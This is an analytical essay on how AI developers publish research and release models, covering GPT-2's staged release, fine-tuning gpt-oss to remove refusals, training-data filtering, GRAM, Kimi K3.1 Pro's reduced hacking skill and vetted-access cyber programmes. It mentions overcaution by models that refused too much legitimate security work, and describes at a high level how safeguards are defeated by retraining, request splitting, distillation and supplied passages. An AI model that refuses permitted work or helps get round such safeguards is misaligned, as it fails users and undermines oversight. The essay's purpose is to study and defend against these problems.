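The best evidence on what the field thought comes from a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. It ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2.

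A majority (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of causing harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what the institution published. This is a modest requirement, and respondents could support it without accepting secrecy.

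Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share particular parts of their work. 84% of respondents chose the strictest answer for a high-level description of the methods, saying researchers must always share it. Only 22% chose that answer for the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share models, code and training data. Responses from academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

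The answers counted in the 78% include "researchers need a very strong reason not to share", so the figure doesn't show that 78% wanted to withhold models. Some respondents may also have been thinking of cost or commercial rights rather than misuse. Still, respondents were most insistent on sharing ideas, which MIRI and Conjecture were most anxious to keep back, and least insistent on sharing weights. The survey is also old for this field, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

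### The commercial turn

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

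One researcher could not imagine DeepMind "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, a model design, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Investors had since complained that Google had given up its early lead, so the company had an obvious motive to stop helping its rivals.

The delays also affected papers that did not reveal Google's methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, the laboratory held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

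Documents about safety were also late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its safety tests, a week after a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the equivalent for its Deep Research model weeks late. By the end of August, 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It is hard to see a late safety report as a form of caution, because a developer can leave out hazardous details and still describe what it tested and found, and people need that information most when they start using the model.

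### Telling caution from self-interest

Outsiders can infer something about a laboratory's motives from what it withholds. A paper that shows Gemini trailing a rival wouldn't help anyone commit a crime, so withholding it can only protect Google. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models is harder to judge, because if it explains how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, a careful laboratory would delay it while OpenAI fixed them. Outsiders can judge such a delay by whether anyone told OpenAI about the weaknesses and whether the paper appeared once they were fixed.

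The length of a delay can also suggest whether its purpose is safety or competitive advantage. A delay for safety should depend on how long defenders need, and someone should be using that time to prepare. A standard six-month delay for all "strategic" research looks more like a way to keep a head start over competitors.

These clues do not help with discoveries about how to train AI more efficiently. A faster training method is an information hazard by Conjecture's definition, but it is also a valuable trade secret for a company that sells AI. A laboratory that feared faster progress and one that cared only about profit would both keep it secret, and many laboratories probably have both motives. Partnership on AI acknowledged in 2021 that it was difficult to distinguish legitimate worries about harm from efforts to protect a company's technology. Whether the laboratory uses the method itself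 may be a clue, since a company that builds stronger models with it is doing little to slow AI progress. But the company can answer that it is more careful than its rivals, and outsiders often cannot find out which methods it uses.

DeepMind's embargo presumably slows the spread of powerful techniques a little, whatever the reason for it, but the motive affects what happens next. A company that withholds results to keep an advantage will publish when the advantage runs out, whether or not anyone is ready, and has no reason to warn defenders in the meantime.

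Keeping results unpublished may also deprive the public of findings it needs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to suppress research on its risks without being held accountable for censorship. Reviewers could also exaggerate the dangers of work by researchers from marginalised groups to justify rejecting it.

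The institute proposed making the decisions public. Publishers would keep an open list of the papers they had rejected, with reasons, and authors could appeal to a second committee. The institute also sketched a scoring system. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of various risks from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for the risk's seriousness, and add up the results. A paper whose average score exceeded a fixed limit would face rejection, further review or stricter conditions. Setting the weights would still require judgement, but publishing them would make it harder for an editor to treat two similar papers differently.

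A public list of dangerous papers would show people what to look for. Even missing papers can be a clue, as in 1942, when Georgy Flerov inferred from the absence of articles on fission that the research had become secret. To avoid giving such clues, Conjecture published its rules but kept its projects secret. People outside the company could criticise the rules, and promptly did, but they could not check whether the company followed them. Conjecture also consults outsiders only when it wants to make something public, so they might stop a careless release but would never hear of a project kept secret for no good reason.

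Someone independent would have to see the withheld work to catch that. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could review publications, much as university committees review experiments on people. The board's usefulness would depend on its members' expertise and on whether the company had to follow its decisions. Researchers might accept a scientific association as the reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest, such associations scored above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, higher than any company. An outside board would still need members acceptable to both the company and its critics. Google's advisory council collapsed over its membership a week after the company announced it.

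## Releasing model weights in stages or with dangerous knowledge removed

A developer who publishes model weights has to take any precautions beforehand. One is staged release, in which the developer publishes weaker versions first and watches for misuse before publishing stronger ones. This approach became famous in 2019, when OpenAI tried it with GPT-2. Another precaution is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Most of the evidence on removing knowledge dates from 2025 and 2026.

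### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, so at first it released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI later released the others.

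| Month in 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on benefits and misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI wanted to learn from each version before releasing the next, and to give others time to adapt. Four outside groups studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure connection to the larger versions.

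At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's writing. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a New York Times article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, much the same as real Times articles. Because hand-picking made the model look better, Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a program screened out the obvious failures instead. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. For fake news, then, OpenAI had released most of the danger by August, and the last three months of delay held back little more. Some readers noticed errors or missing sources but still rated a story credible because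 it sounded plausible.

Detection software gave mixed results. OpenAI's first detector recognised text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy but text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector it released in November reached about 95% on the largest version, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If it misjudges 5% of all texts, human or machine, and one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would also need other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

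The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it learned each ideology fairly quickly. The detector built into Grover, the fake-news model, caught only a small share of the retrained model's output. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would be reason to suspect that account.

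OpenAI also watched online forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone doing so on a large scale. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Meanwhile, students were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later the head of Conjecture, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could rebuild the model using the method it had described and the smaller versions it had released. It published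 the full model for this reason, and also because it had seen little misuse and people had found good uses for the model, such as completing code and correcting grammar.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The decision did get publicity, and Solaiman and colleagues think the press coverage prompted the talk of misuse they found. OpenAI answered that the decision was an experiment and might be wrong, and that the field needed practice in making such decisions before models became dangerous. Its later actions support this answer, since a publicity stunt would hardly have required months of negotiation with universities or a final report that found little misuse. GPT-2 itself did turn out to pose little danger, and it is much weaker than models that now run on a phone. But nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm, because that depends on what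 people would have done with the full model in February.

The episode also left open who should choose the early testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board", because testers picked by the developer might keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

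### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors on its own servers, and did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. This time it relied on a worst-case test instead of a staged release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger version. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

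OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues retrained it to comply, which cut refusals almost to zero and preserved its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons and, separately, at hacking.

The biology training worked better than the hacking training. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by a single point on one test and trailed it on the others. OpenAI had already judged that o3 could not give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss was generally more capable than other open-weight models, but not by much. The hacking training hardly helped. The model failed every exercise on simulated computer networks unless it received hints, as did o3.

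These tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They were somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues retrained it but not the rivals they compared it with. But they were also lenient, because the team did not try retraining the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The team acknowledged that doing so might have made the model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues cautioned against judging releases by marginal risk alone.

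In 2019 OpenAI could observe what people did with the small versions of GPT-2 before it released the large one. A worst-case test provides no such evidence from real users, and its value depends on how well the testers guess what attackers will try. But it can reveal a danger before anyone outside the company has the model. The two methods would work well together if a company were willing to wait.

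### Why missing knowledge may last longer than refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned from an enormous collection of text. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and a little retraining makes it accessible again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that even protections meant to resist retraining could be undone within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

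Developers can also filter the training text, finding and removing hazardous documents before they train the model, so that it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. The attacker must instead find suitable material and teach the model the subject, which takes more expertise than making it stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried this with biology. They used public questions on related but harmless topics as a stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Their filter first checked each document for a list of keywords and kept the roughly 92% that had fewer than two of them. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then be used to identify which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

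The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the second check and dropped every document with two keywords, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. Filtered models scored no better than chance on the hazardous questions when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

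The team then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier protections had lasted. The team also retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous topics, but did not change the filtered models' scores. That is an advantage because companies often retrain open models for their own purposes and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

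The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that running it for longer would cost little. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. As a precaution, the team published its models and filter but withheld the documents the filter had removed.

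The experiment also used only small models that were weak by the standards of 2025 and could not hold a conversation, and it tested them only on multiple-choice questions. It therefore doesn't show how filtering would affect a large model that can carry out a project. An attempt to improve on filtering by adding deliberately false biology to the training text failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

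Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

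The filter must also be thorough. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and saw no clear difference on biology tests. If a fact appears in many documents, a model can probably still learn it after half of them are removed.

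### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Arc Institute, the organisation behind the model, adds in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that the team made sure Evo 2 would not give useful answers to queries about these pathogens.

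The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used Evo 2 and other models to design viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*. Doctors might eventually use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A narrow exclusion can leave much of a model's value intact, at least when there is a fairly clear biological line between what to keep and what to remove.

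Anyone can retrain Evo 2, though, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* points out that researchers did not know how well excluding data from its training would hold up against retraining on the missing kind of data. The results of *Deep Ignorance* don't settle this, because O'Brien and colleagues relied on expert text being hard to assemble, while an attacker filling the gap in Evo 2 would need sequences, which scientists routinely share.

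### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering denies dangerous knowledge to every user, including vaccine researchers who have a good reason to want it. To serve those researchers as well, a developer has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the largest scale. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes a method, developed with the research firm AE Studio, that avoids the need for a second model.

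The method, called GRAM, adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the model for each hazardous subject. The model learns in the usual way when it is trained on ordinary text. When it processes text about virology during training, it can use everything it has learned, but only the virology group can change. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that group, which the developer can later delete or leave in place. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible models, one for each combination of groups kept or deleted.

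The researchers first trained a model on children's stories sorted by topic. After they deleted a topic, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never read any stories about it. They then trained a larger model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and did not harm general performance. It also resisted retraining on a small amount of hazardous text about as well as filtering did. An "unlearning" method, which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model, was easy to reverse.

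The third test repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and deletion removed more of the ability as the models grew. These results are encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards. The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could help a person do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

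With GRAM, the developer of an open-weight model could publish the weights with the hazardous groups deleted and offer the complete model to vetted users through a controlled service. This would depend on the hazardous knowledge being separable from the rest. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to remove cleanly, and hacking appears to be one of them.

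### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with hacking

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, in October 2026. Moonshot said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before publishing the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

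Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many the model could turn into working attacks in three attempts.

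The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5%. For comparison, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, K3, solved 33.3% and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and the test may understate the difference because the model already scored about 90% without the removal. But the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement, fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new training would otherwise have added to K3's score. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

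One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot removed material only from that later training, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer who filtered from the beginning, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might see a larger fall.

The more important reason is probably that hacking is mostly programming. Someone who can read a large body of code, work out what it does, test ideas and keep going after failures has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw, and no filter can remove those skills without ruining the model as a programmer. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this. When the model failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general problem, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and extra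 training in hacking barely improved its results. If adding hacking material to the training data does little, removing it shouldn't do much either. In biology, by contrast, a model may fail because it lacks a particular fact.

A government test confirmed how much ability the model still had. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's leading system of June 2026, on three simulated networks. Only vetted users have access to Mythos 5, and no earlier open-weight model had reached its level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. The model refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't have to modify it. Refusals might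 have put off a casual attacker, though they would not have stopped a skilled one for long.

Moonshot can still say that it met its aim, because stronger closed models existed by the time it released the weights. But that aim allows it to release the best hacking tool that anyone can download, as long as stronger closed models exist.

Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Those 12 days were in effect a short staged release. But the AI Security Institute published its results in December, about a month after the weights came out and too late to affect the decision. If Moonshot had waited longer, it might have learned that its removal of dangerous knowledge was insufficient.

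The company does deserve credit for publishing the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the effect. Without the unfiltered version's score, outsiders would have known only that K3.1 Pro scored 81%, and might have thought the filtering achieved much more than it did.

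### Putting knowledge back, and taking it from defenders

A user can also supply missing knowledge without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An AI system that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, so it complemented filtering well. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

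O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little risk if a person could find the same passages without it. This is less convincing for a model that can combine several papers, spot an error in a plan and suggest a correction than for one that only repeats what it reads. Filtering may therefore protect less as models get better at reasoning from documents, and the tests on small models could not have shown this.

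Defenders lose the removed knowledge too. A virologist studying an outbreak in cattle gets less help from Evo 2 than a colleague who studies viruses that infect bacteria. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody has examined for years, but removing dangerous knowledge made its model worse at this work. Attackers with money and expertise can try to train the ability back in, while a hospital's small IT department will probably use the model as released.

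The loss matters less if defenders can get the full ability elsewhere. A company that runs its model as a service could leave hazardous material out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can search, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. It could also switch on the relevant part of a model trained with GRAM. A developer cannot do either with public weights, because everyone who downloads them gets whatever the developer included.

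## Limiting a model to vetted users or to its developer's own staff

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can offer different models to different users. It can let a power company's security team do things that it refuses an anonymous customer, and it can change these permissions later. Under vetted access, the developer checks a user's identity or purpose before unlocking stronger capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have used this approach since April 2026, mainly to control access to hacking capabilities, which Moonshot found hard to remove.

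### Five precautions and how each can fail

Vetted access combines five precautions. The developer keeps the weights, identifies users, screens their requests, logs what they do, and can cut them off.

Keeping the weights private stops users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. This protection fails at once if someone steals the weights. It can also fail gradually through distillation, in which someone collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.

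Identity checks keep out people who are unwilling to give their names, and they let the developer trace abuse to a person. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while a company supplies its business registration number. But an identity check doesn't show what an applicant intends, and a thief can use an approved person's account. Anthropic therefore requires members to secure their accounts. For example, at least every seven days they must replace the digital keys that give programs access to the model, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

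Classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and block them, can catch an approved user who turns to crime. But an attacker can get past them by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and they may also block requests that a defender needs to make. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

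A developer that keeps logs can look for a pattern over several weeks in requests that seem harmless one at a time. But a log of a bank's security work also shows the bank's weak points, so customers have good reason to object to logging. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, except for internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. Slow misuse by one of those organisations would be harder to reconstruct.

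Withdrawing access prevents further misuse but can't recover what the user already has. Because access can be withdrawn, honest users also depend on decisions they don't control. Anthropic can remove a member at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

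Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its skill at programming and reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

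Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of them might be less careful. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders the model early so that they could fix their software first. Its eleven launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

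Members were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements to get access, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's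 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about five months later. The first Glasswing members therefore had roughly seven months before anyone could download a model of that class.

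### How large the jump was

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The complaint is fair for any withheld model, because the developer benefits from making it sound impressive and controls most of the evidence.

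By June there was enough public evidence for an outside review. The research group Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out how to use it in an attack), two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the jump is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

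Epoch AI found two reasons why other testers had seen little difference between the two models. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 average, but the organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, had already checked it with several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantages were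 probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

This uneven result strengthens the case for withholding Mythos Preview. Attackers need to exploit flaws, and the model was much better at that than anything else they could get. Defenders outside Glasswing could already do much of the searching for flaws with public models, if they could pay for it. But they lost a way to avoid a lot of manual checking, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that the flaw is real.

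### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected users.

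Fable 5's safeguards worked by avoiding whole subjects. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passed higher-risk requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 also gave poorer answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it seems to have managed the June release by giving up much of the precision. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, acknowledged that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. Rerouting a request is at least better for users than refusing it, and an attacker whose request is rerouted gains only what a model already on sale could provide.

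Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, according to Anthropic, the handover happened in under 5% of sessions. Testing also found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards for any request. Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days. The 5% figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about security, so it doesn't show how often security engineers lost access to the stronger model.

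Anthropic released updated versions at the start of September, partly in response to criticism that the model refused too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But in October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described its public models as blocking most security work. People who needed more access had to apply for one of three tiers.

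The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organisations and covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, and normally covers up to 75 people. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and those that transfer money between banks. Glasswing's members moved to this tier, though even there Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data. Mythos 5.2, its latest restricted model, is still available only to vetted organisations.

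### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. When it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in May 2026, both individual defenders and companies could apply. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | What it was for | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work, under standard safeguards | No special vetting |
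| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking repairs | OpenAI vets and approves the user, whose login must resist phishing |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks to test defences, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification, controls on the account and monitoring for misuse |

OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with a request that a defender might make, for a working demonstration of a published flaw to check that a repair had succeeded. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a way to check which versions of the software were affected. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system, and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live system and checked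 that it worked on a vulnerable test copy.

The request to test a live system included no evidence that the user owned it or had permission to test it, so the safety of the answer depended mostly on OpenAI's vetting of the user and on any monitoring that could catch a vetting mistake. Even approved users could not get help with stealing passwords or deploying malicious software.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Its access levels therefore limited which requests the model would fulfill for each user, whereas Anthropic in April had withheld its whole model, Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* contrasted the two approaches and reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts,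 this difference could easily be due to chance.

The two companies' methods have since become more alike. With Fable 5, Anthropic adopted OpenAI's approach of offering one model to everyone, with stricter safeguards for the public. OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In August it reorganised its programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced work such as confirming that an attack succeeds. OpenAI tells members to use either level only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. In September it limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

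In November, OpenAI released its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses a danger that vetting can't, because a model may do more than an honest user asked.

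### Cloned voices

OpenAI had earlier limited access to Voice Engine because the model could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company previewed it in March 2024 and let a few partners test it for uses such as translating videos and restoring the speech of patients who had lost it. The partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also added an inaudible watermark to the audio so that it could trace recordings.

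OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. A year later, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine to the public. Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so the restriction probably did little to reduce fraud overall.

### Who chooses, and who is left out

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whom to trust. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the two months after April lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can build products that its competitors can't match. The developer can also charge for a model that it describes as too dangerous to sell freely. The danger may still be real, but the developer has a financial interest in both the restriction and the exceptions.

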